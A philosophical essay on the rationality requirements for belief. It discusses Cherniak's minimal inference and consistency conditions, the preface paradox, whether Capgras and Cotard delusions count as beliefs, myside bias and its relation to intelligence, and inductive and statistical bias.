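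Suppose a person believes whatever she would say yes to, and her beliefs need not be rational at all. She need not draw any conclusions from them, and any number of them may contradict one another. Then we can't predict what she will do. Even if she wants bread and believes that the shop is open, she might never conclude that she could buy some there, or she might also believe that the shop is closed and act on that belief instead. Philosophers who reject any rationality requirement on belief, often with delusions in mind, would dispute this inference.

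If a theory of belief instead requires believers to be perfectly rational, it can't help us predict any creature with limited time and memory, because it counts none of them as believers. A perfectly rational believer does everything that would serve her desires if her beliefs were true, so she has to draw every useful conclusion from them, however difficult. Generations of mathematicians accepted the axioms of arithmetic without being able to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from them. By this standard, they didn't really believe the axioms. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would have limits.

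We do use people's beliefs to predict what they will do, so the right condition must lie between these extremes. Cherniak states it in two parts. The minimal inference condition is that a believer would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her. If a woman living below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, we expect her to conclude that it will break and to leave. If she never drew any conclusion of this kind, she would not have the beliefs. The minimal consistency condition is that she would remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among her beliefs. This condition covers hidden inconsistencies like the one about whales as well as open ones like "it is raining and it isn't".

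He adds that a believer must not do too many things that make no sense given her beliefs. Otherwise we could credit a creature that behaved at random with any beliefs we liked, because it would sooner or later do some things that made sense given those beliefs.

These conditions also explain why contradictions do so little damage in practice. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that whales have hair and that they don't. The first belief implies that either whales have hair or the moon is made of cheese. Together with the second belief, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Someone who drew every possible conclusion from her beliefs would therefore believe everything if just two of them contradicted each other. Real people never draw the conclusion about the moon, since it would be of no use to them.

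Cherniak distinguishes what someone must do to have beliefs from what she ought to do. He says a rational person ought to make all the useful inferences that are feasible for her. People often fail to do this, for example because they are tired or careless, and still keep their beliefs. But on his account, someone whose reasoning fell below a much lower minimum would have no beliefs at all.

### Whether "some" is too vague

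The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could guide us in choosing a minimum once we give up perfection. "Some, but not all" doesn't seem to answer this question, since it could mean one inference or a million.

Cherniak replies in part that vague claims can be useful. If someone is about to sit on an antique chair, it helps to tell them it is fragile, even if nobody has measured how much weight it can bear. He also thinks that belief is a cluster concept, meaning that a creature must make some inferences to have beliefs, but no particular inference is required, except perhaps a few very obvious ones.

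Cherniak thinks that psychology can fill in the details. Some inferences are harder than others for human beings, and we make allowance for that and for memory. If a man is thinking both that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing the trumpet, it would be very strange if he didn't see what follows, but much less strange if he had only one of these beliefs in mind. Cherniak therefore applies a stricter condition to beliefs that someone is currently considering than to those merely stored in memory. More than forty years later, Sommer and Lombrozo found what he would have predicted. Participants contradicted themselves less often when the relevant beliefs had just come to mind, and they tended to correct themselves when they saw their answers together.

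This makes the requirement informative about people, but I think it is less informative about other systems. If we don't know which inferences are easy for a system or how its memory works, we can't say in advance what it should manage, and we might be tempted to set the level at whatever it does manage. The requirement still excludes some creatures. Cherniak describes one that infers from "it is raining" only that it is raining and it is raining, then that it is raining and it is raining and it is raining, and so on. All its inferences are valid, but it has no beliefs, because none of these inferences could ever help it to do anything. A creature that never corrected any contradiction, even an obvious one, would also fail the requirement.

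### The cost of checking everything

An example in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, 2004) illustrates Cherniak's claim that perfect consistency is out of reach for finite creatures. Someone's beliefs involve 100 simple propositions, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. This allows 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, combinations of true and false. Her beliefs link the propositions in complicated ways, with "if", "or" and "not", and are consistent if at least one combination makes all her beliefs true. In the worst case, she would have to check every combination to find out. At a millionth of a second each, this would take about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe, and people have far more than 100 beliefs.

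The calculation describes the worst case. Computer programs designed for such problems skip most of the possibilities and often handle thousands of propositions quickly. But no known method is fast in every case, so a mind that had to guarantee its own consistency could fail to finish checking its beliefs within its lifetime.

Keeping beliefs in separate groups makes the task far easier. If the 100 propositions fall into ten groups of ten and she checks each group by itself, she has 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 possibilities to go through, which takes about a hundredth of a second. Johnson-Laird and colleagues suggest that people do something like this, since what you believe about Walt Whitman has little to do with what you believe about golf. But contradictions between groups then go unnoticed. Cherniak describes the same arrangement, in which people recall different beliefs in different situations.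 Unlike the division Davidson describes, this one doesn't come from a conflict of motives.

People also make mistakes when all the relevant statements are in front of them. Johnson-Laird and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a few short statements could all be true. One example pairs "The tray is portable or else not both beautiful and heavy", where exactly one of the two alternatives has to hold, with "The tray is portable and not beautiful". Most people think these are compatible. But if the second statement is true, the tray is portable and, because it isn't beautiful, it can't be both beautiful and heavy. Both alternatives then hold, so the first statement is false. Participants were right 27 per cent of the time on misleading problems like this one, against 86 per cent on similar problems that weren't misleading. Johnson-Laird and colleagues attribute these errors to people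 picturing what is true in each possibility and losing track of what is false.

So no finite mind can be sure of being perfectly consistent. We could still regard perfect consistency as the ideal that we fall short of, just as nobody plays perfect chess.

### The preface paradox

A 1965 puzzle by the logician David Makinson casts doubt even on the ideal of consistency. A careful author has checked every claim in her new history book and believes each one. But she knows that long books, including her own earlier ones, nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that there are bound to be some errors. She now believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false. She knows these beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems entirely reasonable.

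Suppose that the book makes 100 claims, that she is 99 per cent sure of each, and that they are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The probability that they are all true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so she should be about 63 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake. With 459 claims she should be more than 99 per cent confident that it does, and so more certain of the preface than of any single claim in the book. These figures depend on the claims being independent. If they all came from one document and were either all true or all false, she could be 99 per cent sure of the whole book.

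The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who worked on a similar puzzle about lotteries, rejected the rule that someone who believes each of several things should also believe all of them together. On this view the author can keep her inconsistent beliefs, as long as she doesn't combine them all into one large claim. Critics reply that we combine beliefs all the time, as when a detective uses several clues to identify a murderer. But combining a few well-supported beliefs lowers the probability only slightly. Ten independent claims that are each 99 per cent likely still have about a 90 per cent chance of all being true, so the detective can usually still combine the clues.

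Another reply is that the author doesn't strictly believe the claims, but has a degree of confidence in each. She can be 99 per cent confident in each claim, 37 per cent confident that all of them are true and 63 per cent confident that there is at least one error, without any conflict. The requirement of consistency then becomes a requirement that degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. This removes the paradox, but it gives up, or at least makes less central, the ordinary notion of belief that we use to explain why people do things. The new requirement is also no easier for finite creatures to meet, because checking whether degrees of confidence are coherent includes checking ordinary consistency as the special case in which every degree is 100 per cent.

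The author might also be consistent if she is committed to less than every statement in her book. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has suggested that someone who publishes a book claims only that the great majority of its statements are true, which is compatible with a few errors. That may be right about publishing, but it seems less plausible about belief, because if you asked her about each claim in turn, she would say she believed it.

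I find Kyburg's reply the most natural for ordinary beliefs, partly because the author would have to drop a claim arbitrarily to become consistent. She could drop any one, say the fifty-seventh, and the rest would be compatible with the preface. But that claim is 99 per cent likely to be true, and she has no more reason to drop it than any other.

The woman who contradicts herself about whales is in a different position from the author. If several statements can't all be true, at least one of them is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100 per cent. For her three statements, that is an average of at least 33 per cent, so she can't reasonably be 99 per cent sure of each one. The author has 101 statements, counting the one in the preface, so the average need be only about 1 per cent.

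## People with delusions that resist evidence

The people who contradicted themselves about whales tended to correct themselves once they saw their answers side by side, but someone with a delusion may see the conflict just as clearly and keep the belief. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Delusions are therefore an obvious possible counterexample to the view that having a belief requires responding to evidence at least to some extent.

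### A woman who thought her husband was a copy

Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor has replaced someone close to you. *Capgras Syndrome Triggered by Marital Separation* describes a 46-year-old American woman with no psychiatric history who learned that her husband was having an affair and wanted a divorce. Within days she was convinced that he was an identical copy of her real husband, "pretending to care". Soon she thought the same about her 14-year-old daughter, who looked exactly right to her except for something missing in her eyes. She began locking her bedroom door at night and refused to eat meals that her husband had made. Her sister, who went with her to the clinic, described the conviction as unshakeable.

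In a 1979 interview quoted in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021), an examiner asked a patient who claimed to have two families whether that was unusual. The patient called it unbelievable, had tried and failed to understand it, and thought it perfectly understandable that the examiner might have doubts. The patient even said that telling the story felt like making it up, but still believed it.

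The usual explanation is that the brain processes a familiar face along two pathways. One identifies the face, and the other produces an emotional response, which researchers can measure through tiny changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can't identify faces, but their skin may still react to the people they love. The reverse seems to happen in Capgras delusion, so someone can see that a man looks like their husband but not feel the usual emotional response to him. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) reports that people normally respond more strongly to familiar faces than unfamiliar ones, and that people with Capgras delusion don't.

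This can't be the whole explanation, because some people with damage to the front of the brain lose the emotional response without developing the delusion, as Smithies, Lennon and Samuels point out in *Delusions and Madmen*. Many researchers therefore add a second factor, such as a fault in the way the patient evaluates beliefs. The original patient, whom the French psychiatrists Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux described in 1923, is also hard to explain. According to *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, she thought there had been about 80 duplicates of her husband, with impostors being replaced by new impostors. Nobody expects to feel warmth towards an impostor, so the lack of it shouldn't suggest that the impostor has been replaced too.

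### Whether a delusion can be a belief

These three claims can't all be true: all beliefs respond to evidence, delusions don't respond to evidence, and delusions are beliefs. Philosophers disagree about which one to give up.

Patients' behaviour is a good reason to call delusions beliefs. If the woman believed that a stranger was living in her house, it makes sense that she locked her door. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes an 84-year-old man who told his wife that she wasn't his wife, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. Patients also draw conclusions from their delusions. One patient with Cotard delusion, the conviction of being dead, visited South Africa and concluded from the heat that it must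 be hell.

By contrast, many people with Capgras delusion show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the supposed impostor, according to Smithies and colleagues. Someone who really believed her husband had vanished would surely look for him. For reasons like this, some philosophers think delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks some delusions are in-between states of believing. On his view, believing something means being disposed to speak, act, reason and feel in the ways typical of that belief. If someone has some of these dispositions and lacks others, there may be no fact about whether she believes it. His best-known example of in-between belief is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose unguarded reactions and judgements about particular people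 are systematically racist.

Smithies and colleagues object that if Juliet doesn't definitely believe in equality, it is hard to explain why she keeps affirming it. They prefer to say that she has conflicting beliefs. But Schwitzgebel can explain her affirmations by her disposition to make them, and the rest of her behaviour by the dispositions she lacks. His view seems plausible for a patient who calmly shares a house with a supposed impostor, and much less so for the woman who locked her door. The two cases may need different answers. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019) note in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* that researchers have mostly reported Capgras delusion in single cases. Their own search of medical records added only 34 cases.

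### Helton's argument from the norm of revision

Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, claims only that people must be able to follow the evidence, not that they usually do.

If you believe there is fruit in the bowl on the kitchen table, and then see that the bowl is empty, you ought to change your mind. Helton calls this the norm of revision. But you are obliged to change your mind only if you can do so with the mental mechanisms and skills you already have. A woman who can't read Mandarin isn't obliged to correct a belief by looking at a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. It follows that anyone who has a belief and strong enough evidence against it is able to revise it, so a state that she can't revise in response to such evidence is not a belief.

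A person can have this ability and be unable to use it. For example, someone may be so fond of a friend that she can't accept overwhelming evidence that the friend stole from her. Helton says this person still has the mechanisms needed to change her mind, because she would change it if she lost her fondness for the friend.

Helton contrasts this with the imaginary case of Sheryl, who learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this one view, though the rest of her mind works normally. When the market moves to Sundays, Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about it from friends and comes across the market one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays and must instead be supposing it, pretending or doing something similar.

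Helton admits that this sounds odd, but she argues that someone can sincerely assert a claim, act on it and reason from it without believing it. Her example is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, whose elaborate fantasy that her uncle is a vampire affects much of what she says and does. Underneath, Carolyn believes that he is molesting her. But Sheryl has no such hidden belief about Sundays. And if the lesion struck while the market was still on Fridays, nothing Sheryl said or did that week would change, yet on Helton's view she would have lost a belief.

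The weak step in Helton's argument is the inference from obligation to ability. Helton herself says that a norm is "a measuring tape, not a whip", and someone can fail to meet a standard that they are unable to meet. A man can be too short for the police force even though he can't grow. Likewise, if following the evidence is a constitutive standard for beliefs, in the sense explained earlier, Sheryl has a belief that fails to meet it. Helton might reply that her norm is about when people deserve blame, and that nobody deserves blame for what they can't help. That would be a good reason not to blame Sheryl, but not obviously a reason to deny that she has the belief.

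Flores accepts Helton's conclusion but not her argument. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores objects that animals have beliefs without having obligations. Her own argument starts from what the concept of belief is for. When we say that someone believes the shop is closed, we tell others that it may be worth showing her the open door, so calling Sheryl's fixed idea a belief would mislead them. We do use the concept this way, but we also use it to predict where Sheryl will be on Friday, and calling her idea a belief works well for that purpose.

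### Flores's reply about delusions

Flores thinks that people with delusions are like the tired grandmaster who overlooks a mate in one. They have the ability to respond to evidence, but other factors "mask" that ability, stopping it from working without removing it. For someone with Capgras delusion, the strange feeling comes back every time she looks at her husband, and seems to confirm that he is an impostor. Giving up the delusion would mean admitting that something had gone badly wrong with her mind. She may also have a strong tendency to jump to conclusions.

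Some of Flores's evidence comes from how patients handle objections. One patient, J.K., said she was dead. When doctors asked whether she could feel her heart beat, she said she could, but that this didn't show she was alive. She agreed that the doctors wouldn't feel their own hearts if they were dead, but said her experience was unique. She reasoned poorly, but she didn't ignore the evidence. In experiments by the psychologist Todd Woodward and others, evidence against strongly held beliefs led people with schizophrenia to revise them somewhat, though less than other people did.

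The writer Esmé Weijun Wang has described how, while she believed she was dead, she avoided evidence that she was alive. Flores argues that people would have little reason to avoid evidence that couldn't affect their beliefs. But Wang says that such evidence pointed to her insanity, so she may have been avoiding distress.

Flores's best evidence is that some patients do change their minds. LU, another patient who said she was dead, told her doctors she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she didn't move. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week of her first assessment, the delusion seemed to have gone. A patient with Capgras delusion wondered how the supposed impostor could know about events from forty years earlier, and eventually worked out that the woman had been the real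 Mary all along. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps patients collect and weigh evidence about their beliefs, also reduces delusions. The average effect in the studies Flores cites is small to medium, and the therapy doesn't work at all for many patients.

### Bortolotti's comparison with ordinary beliefs

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti would rather give up the idea that beliefs must be rational than deny that delusions are beliefs. *Précis of Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (Bortolotti 2012) summarises her book, which argues that the irrationality of delusions differs only in degree from that of racial prejudice, superstition and self-deception. People also cling to flattering beliefs about themselves, such as that their everyday decisions were good. For example, a man who is proud of the house he chose may make excuses for every leak. Flores also includes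 religious and political convictions among the beliefs that people rarely revise, though some philosophers doubt that religious faith is a kind of belief.

If a woman with Capgras delusion explains away all the evidence that her husband really is her husband, that alone is no reason to deny that she believes he is an impostor. Racists explain away counterexamples too, and nobody thinks they therefore lack racist beliefs.

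This is a good argument against anyone who says that people must respond well to evidence most of the time to have beliefs. It is much less effective against Helton and Flores, because the racist may be able to give up his prejudice even if he never does. Smithies and colleagues add that Bortolotti's own description of what beliefs do includes being sensitive to evidence. They think that if prejudices are sensitive enough to count as beliefs, delusions probably are too.

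### Testing for a masked ability

The masking reply is hard to test. If patients who change their minds are counted as having the ability, and patients who don't are counted as having it but masked, no patient could be evidence against the claim.

Flores does say what would count against it. An attitude isn't a belief if someone receives evidence in suitable conditions, with no masks, and still doesn't update it. Imagining is not believing by this test, because someone grading papers at home can keep imagining a tropical holiday while seeing that she is in her apartment. But the test is useful only if we can tell that the masks are gone without checking whether the person changed her mind.

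Doctors could list the masks they suspect in a Capgras patient in advance and try to remove them. They could measure whether her skin was again responding more strongly to her husband's face than to a stranger's. Someone she trusted could go through the evidence with her when she was rested and calm. They would also have to check that she understood the evidence and that she revised other firm beliefs normally. If all of this went well and her conviction still didn't weaken over several months, the best explanation would be that she couldn't revise it. There might always be some further mask, but anyone proposing one would need evidence for it other than her failure to change her mind. If instead her confidence fell whenever the doctors removed a mask and rose when it returned, that would be strong evidence for Flores's view.

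Existing evidence falls short of this. LU's doubts during the conversation suggest that she could respond to evidence at the time. Her delusion disappeared within a week, but this is weaker evidence because the illness might have passed by itself. Flores thinks it unlikely that patients lose the ability to respond to evidence when a delusion begins and regain it when the delusion ends. But people do lose and recover abilities, such as speech after a stroke.

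Treatment raises a similar problem. Some patients improve after a course that teaches them to notice and work around their own biases. Flores describes this as removing masks that hide an ability the patients already have. By Helton's standard, though, a person who needs lessons in Mandarin can't yet read it, and perhaps a patient who needs lessons in checking evidence can't yet revise the delusion. Flores doubts that a few sessions of therapy could create a new ability. She may be right about the basic capacity to weigh evidence, but people can learn a useful method in an afternoon. If a patient responds as soon as someone reminds her to consider other explanations, she probably had the ability already. This is less clear if she responds only after weeks of instruction.

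Brain damage is the most difficult case for Flores. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* discusses research on stroke patients that linked misidentification delusions to two sets of brain areas. One is active when things feel familiar. The other, at the right front of the brain, is active when something violates our expectations, which is part of evaluating beliefs. A fault in the first could mask the ability to respond to evidence by supplying misleading experiences, while a fault in the second looks more like damage to the ability itself. Flores says that delusions usually pass, except those that come with degenerative brain disease. Masking therefore seems a good explanation for LU and for patients who respond to therapy, but nobody has shown that it holds for every delusion.

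### One belief and a whole system of beliefs

If the woman with Capgras delusion couldn't revise her belief about her husband, she would still have a mind. When she locked her bedroom door, she relied on knowing where the door was, how the lock worked and that it was night, and she based all of these beliefs on evidence. Tony Stone and Andy Young, whom Smithies and colleagues quote, describe Capgras delusion as "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality". Even if Helton is right that such a state isn't a belief, the woman still has thousands of other beliefs. Schizophrenia often brings delusions on several connected themes, but a patient who thinks that the neighbours are spying on her through the television still needs ordinary knowledge, such as where the television is.

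If none of her beliefs followed the evidence, she might reach for a door where there had been one in her childhood home, and keep reaching after her hand hit the wall. Describing her beliefs would no longer help us predict her actions, and Davidson's and Cherniak's reasons for saying she had beliefs would no longer apply.

Smithies and colleagues think that even she could have beliefs. They accept that actual delusions are probably rational enough to meet a low minimum, but deny that the concept of belief includes any minimum of rationality. They imagine a patient with "super-Capgras" delusion, who feels utterly convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife. The feeling has no intelligible basis in evidence and plays no sensible part in what he says, does or infers. They say he still believes that she has been replaced, because being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for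 believing it. They then imagine that all his beliefs are like this, and finally a whole community of such people. Since irrationality comes in degrees, they think it would be arbitrary to count every real patient as having beliefs but exclude these imaginary ones.

A line can be blurred without being arbitrary. A man with no hair is bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from others. The argument by Smithies and colleagues therefore depends mostly on the feeling of conviction. If the patient never says, does or infers anything that fits the belief, something else has to make it a belief about his wife rather than about something else. Smithies and colleagues answer that being convinced of one thing feels different from being convinced of another, though they defer a full theory of this. If they are right, a creature whose beliefs all ignored the evidence could have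 a mind because of its conscious feelings. Their argument gives no reason to credit a system with beliefs if it has no such feelings and never responds to evidence.

Such a system could still do well for a while. Flores describes caterpillars that find food by climbing towards the light, which normally leads them up a tree to the leaves. If someone puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve. Bees, by contrast, seem to update their mental maps when another bee's dance indicates where pollen is. Flores thinks that bees probably have beliefs, and that the caterpillars' climbing doesn't require any. That seems right, and it suggests that a mind has to respond to evidence in some areas, even if some of its beliefs never do.

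## Intelligent reasoners who remain biased

Someone can respond to evidence in every area of her life and still judge it unfairly. One form of this is myside bias, the tendency to look for, produce and judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinion. Nearly everyone tested shows it. Some other errors of reasoning are weaker in more intelligent people, but the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak looked for this pattern in many studies of myside bias and found almost no sign of it.

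### Myside bias and test scores

In one study, participants above the median in intelligence favoured an American car over a German one just as much as those below it, Stanovich, West and Toplak report in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). One group read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4 per cent said the United States should ban it. Another group read the same figure about an American car, the Ford Explorer, for which it was true, and only 51.4 per cent said Germany should ban it.

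Other tasks gave the same result. Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of university. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance didn't correlate with cognitive ability. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people flawed experiments to criticise. Those with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms whether or not they liked the results, but their bias against results they disliked was just as large. Across eight such comparisons in two experiments with 1,484 university students, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that more able students were less biased.

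Most of these participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this can hide a correlation. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it predicts success much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. However, several of the correlations were zero, and students still differ quite a lot in ability.

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested 274 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each judged 80 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which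 would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.30 with the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with myside bias was 0.11, which would mean that more reflective people were slightly more biased, but it is small enough to be due to chance. So a reflective Democrat would tend to make fewer mistakes than an unreflective one, but her judgements would lean towards her party about as much. In a second study, on COVID-19 vaccines, Hubeny and colleagues again found no trait that reliably went with less myside bias. Cognitive reflection isn't the same as intelligence, but Shane Frederick, who devised the test, reported a correlation of 0.44 between it and scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

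Some researchers think ability makes the bias worse. In a study published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked people to read a table about a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used it, 223 got better, and of 128 who didn't, 107 got better. The cream's users did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved against 84 per cent of the others, but people may think the cream works because 223 is the larger number. People who were good with numbers usually got this right. When Kahan and colleagues presented the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, these people did much better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and the gap was wider for them than for less numerate people.

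The result has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* lists studies in which numerate people were more biased, equally biased and less biased. Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) note that people with more education are often more divided on controversial science, but two groups can come to disagree more because they know different things, without either judging new evidence less fairly. Knowledge of the topic may reduce bias where general ability doesn't. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students who already knew more about the subject gave more balanced attention to the two sides while reading and more balanced arguments afterwards.

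### Biases that fall as ability rises

Suppose you win a prize if you draw a red bean, and you can draw from a bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or from one with 8 in 100. Many people choose the second bowl because it has more red beans, although their chance of winning is 8 per cent instead of 10. This mistake, called denominator neglect, is less common among people with higher cognitive ability. Belief bias, in which what people know about the world interferes with their logic, is also less common among them. For example, many people accept the argument "all living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises.

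Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, also found that many biases besides myside bias were unrelated to cognitive ability. These included anchoring, where people give higher estimates after considering a high number, and framing, where people react differently to two descriptions of the same thing. Yet in *The Bias that Divides Us* (Quillette, 2020), Stanovich says that almost every bias, including anchoring and framing, falls as intelligence rises, and calls myside bias the outlier.

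Much of the disagreement seems to come from the design of the experiments. Studies find that bias is independent of ability when each participant sees only one version of a problem, as in the study of the two cars. People who see both versions can notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently, and more able people are better at this. So myside bias is less of an outlier than the essay suggests. But in everyday life, too, people usually see only one version.

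Instructions also matter. In tests of belief bias, experimenters usually tell people to assume that even implausible premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. But nobody told the participants in the car study to imagine how they would feel if the car were American. Cognitive ability may help people set their opinions aside once they know they should, without helping them notice when to do it.

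Stanovich and Toplak offer another explanation in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023). In their example, a visitor to another planet could easily accept that roses there are always brown, but would want to argue on hearing that the inhabitants considered left-handed people morally inferior. They think myside bias protects convictions that people are emotionally committed to. This fits the finding that someone who is very biased about one issue need not be very biased about another, while some issues make nearly everyone biased. It also helps explain why people who say they value evidence against their opinions show no less myside bias than others.

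### Whether favouring one's own side is a mistake

Stanovich points out that it can be reasonable to judge evidence partly by what one already believes, because studies differ in quality and a surprising result is some reason to think a study went wrong. Myside bias may therefore not always be an error, although the discussion so far has treated it as one.

Suppose a doctor has good grounds for being 95 per cent sure that a drug works. She reads a new study of a kind that is sound 90 per cent of the time. A sound study gives the right answer, and a botched one is equally likely to give either answer. If the study finds that the drug works, her confidence that the study is sound should rise from 90 to about 94 per cent. If it finds that the drug doesn't work, her confidence should fall to about 47 per cent. She is therefore right to rate two equally careful studies very differently when only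 one supports what she already believes.

But the unwelcome study should also reduce her confidence in the drug from 95 to 50 per cent, so she would be wrong to dismiss it and stay at 95. She would also go wrong if her original 95 per cent came from hope, because her updated figure would still reflect that hope. Stanovich describes a professor who knows the evidence that intelligence is partly heritable but wishes that it weren't. The professor can reasonably judge a new study by what the evidence so far supports, but not by the wish. Experiments on myside bias often can't separate these two cases, so they probably count some reasonable people as biased. The bias in the car study is harder to excuse, because both groups got the same statistic from the same source.

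### Rationality and intelligence

Stanovich concludes that intelligence and rationality are different. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rational thinking as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Intelligence tests measure neither directly. Scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence, typically at 0.20 to 0.35, which accounts for only about 4 to 12 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

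The bat-and-ball question illustrates Stanovich's point. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, though they could surely all have done the algebra. An ordinary intelligence test states the problem clearly and doesn't suggest a wrong answer. A test of rationality also depends on whether people use their skills when nothing prompts them to, so it partly measures a propensity, in the sense used earlier.

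One objection is that the tests are incomplete. Many psychologists define intelligence to include making good decisions, and by that definition someone who judges evidence unfairly is to that extent less intelligent, whatever her IQ. Multiple Intelligences Oasis, a website devoted to the theory that people have several separate intelligences, notes that the 2013 paper looked only at measured IQ and raises the question of whether people who are good at understanding others might be less biased. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that rationality might seem to be part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Stanovich and West reply that science advances by separating concepts and that merging these two gains nothing.

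This disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" means, and it matters less here than it does to psychologists who design tests. General intelligence, in the sense of broad competence, may well include more than IQ, but it can't require complete freedom from myside bias, since nearly everyone shows some.

### A learner with no assumptions

So far "bias" has meant cognitive bias, a systematic departure from good reasoning. Computer scientists also talk about inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Statisticians call a method biased if its estimates are, on average, too high or too low. A mind could have one of these biases without having the others, so the claim that minds must be unbiased could mean three different things.

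The claim about inductive bias is false, because a learner without any couldn't generalise, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980. Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether they are red or brown, spotted or plain, and tall or short. That makes eight kinds, and since each could be edible or poisonous, there are 2^8 = 256 possible answers to the question of which kinds are edible. Once a learner has tried five kinds and found out whether each is edible, 2^3 = 8 answers still fit what it knows, one for each combination of edible and poisonous among the other three. Each untried kind is edible in four of these answers and poisonous in the other four. A learner that treats all the answers alike can remember what it has tried, but it has no reason to expect an untried kind to be edible rather than poisonous, or the reverse.

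To do better, it has to assume something, such as that similar mushrooms have similar effects. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, show that no such assumption is best in general. All learners do equally well on average if every possible answer is given equal weight, every mistake counts as equally bad, and learners are tested only on cases they haven't seen. With the mushrooms, any set of three predictions gets 1.5 right on average, so assuming that similar mushrooms have similar effects works no better than assuming the opposite or tossing a coin. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for programs that search for the best solution to a problem.

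The theorems give every possible answer equal weight, which is a questionable assumption. With more than a few features, the great majority of possible answers are ones in which a mushroom's appearance is unrelated to whether it is safe. If the world were like that, nobody could learn from experience. The theorems therefore imply that a good learner succeeds because its assumptions suit its surroundings, not that all learners are equally good in the actual world. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, so some learners are better than others on their measure.

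Any system that learns about cases it hasn't met must have some inductive bias, so general intelligence requires one whether or not it works the way human intelligence does. The bias need not be fixed, since a learner can start out expecting spotted mushrooms to be alike and drop that expectation after a few counterexamples.

### Why a biased estimate can be closer to the truth

Statistical bias isn't always a fault either. Suppose the temperature outside is 2 °C and a thermometer's readings are right on average but have a variance of 4, so their average squared error is also 4. One person reports each reading as it is, and another halves it first.

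The person who halves the readings reports 1 °C on average, which is 1 degree too low. But halving also cuts the variance of the readings to a quarter, from 4 to 1. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, so hers is 1 + 1 = 2. By this measure, her biased reports are closer to the truth than the unbiased ones, which have an error of 4.

On a day when it is 10 °C, she reports 5 on average. Her average squared error is 25 + 1 = 26, while the other person's is still 4. She is in effect assuming that it is near freezing, so halving helps only when the temperature is within about 3.5 degrees of zero, which is more likely in January than in May.

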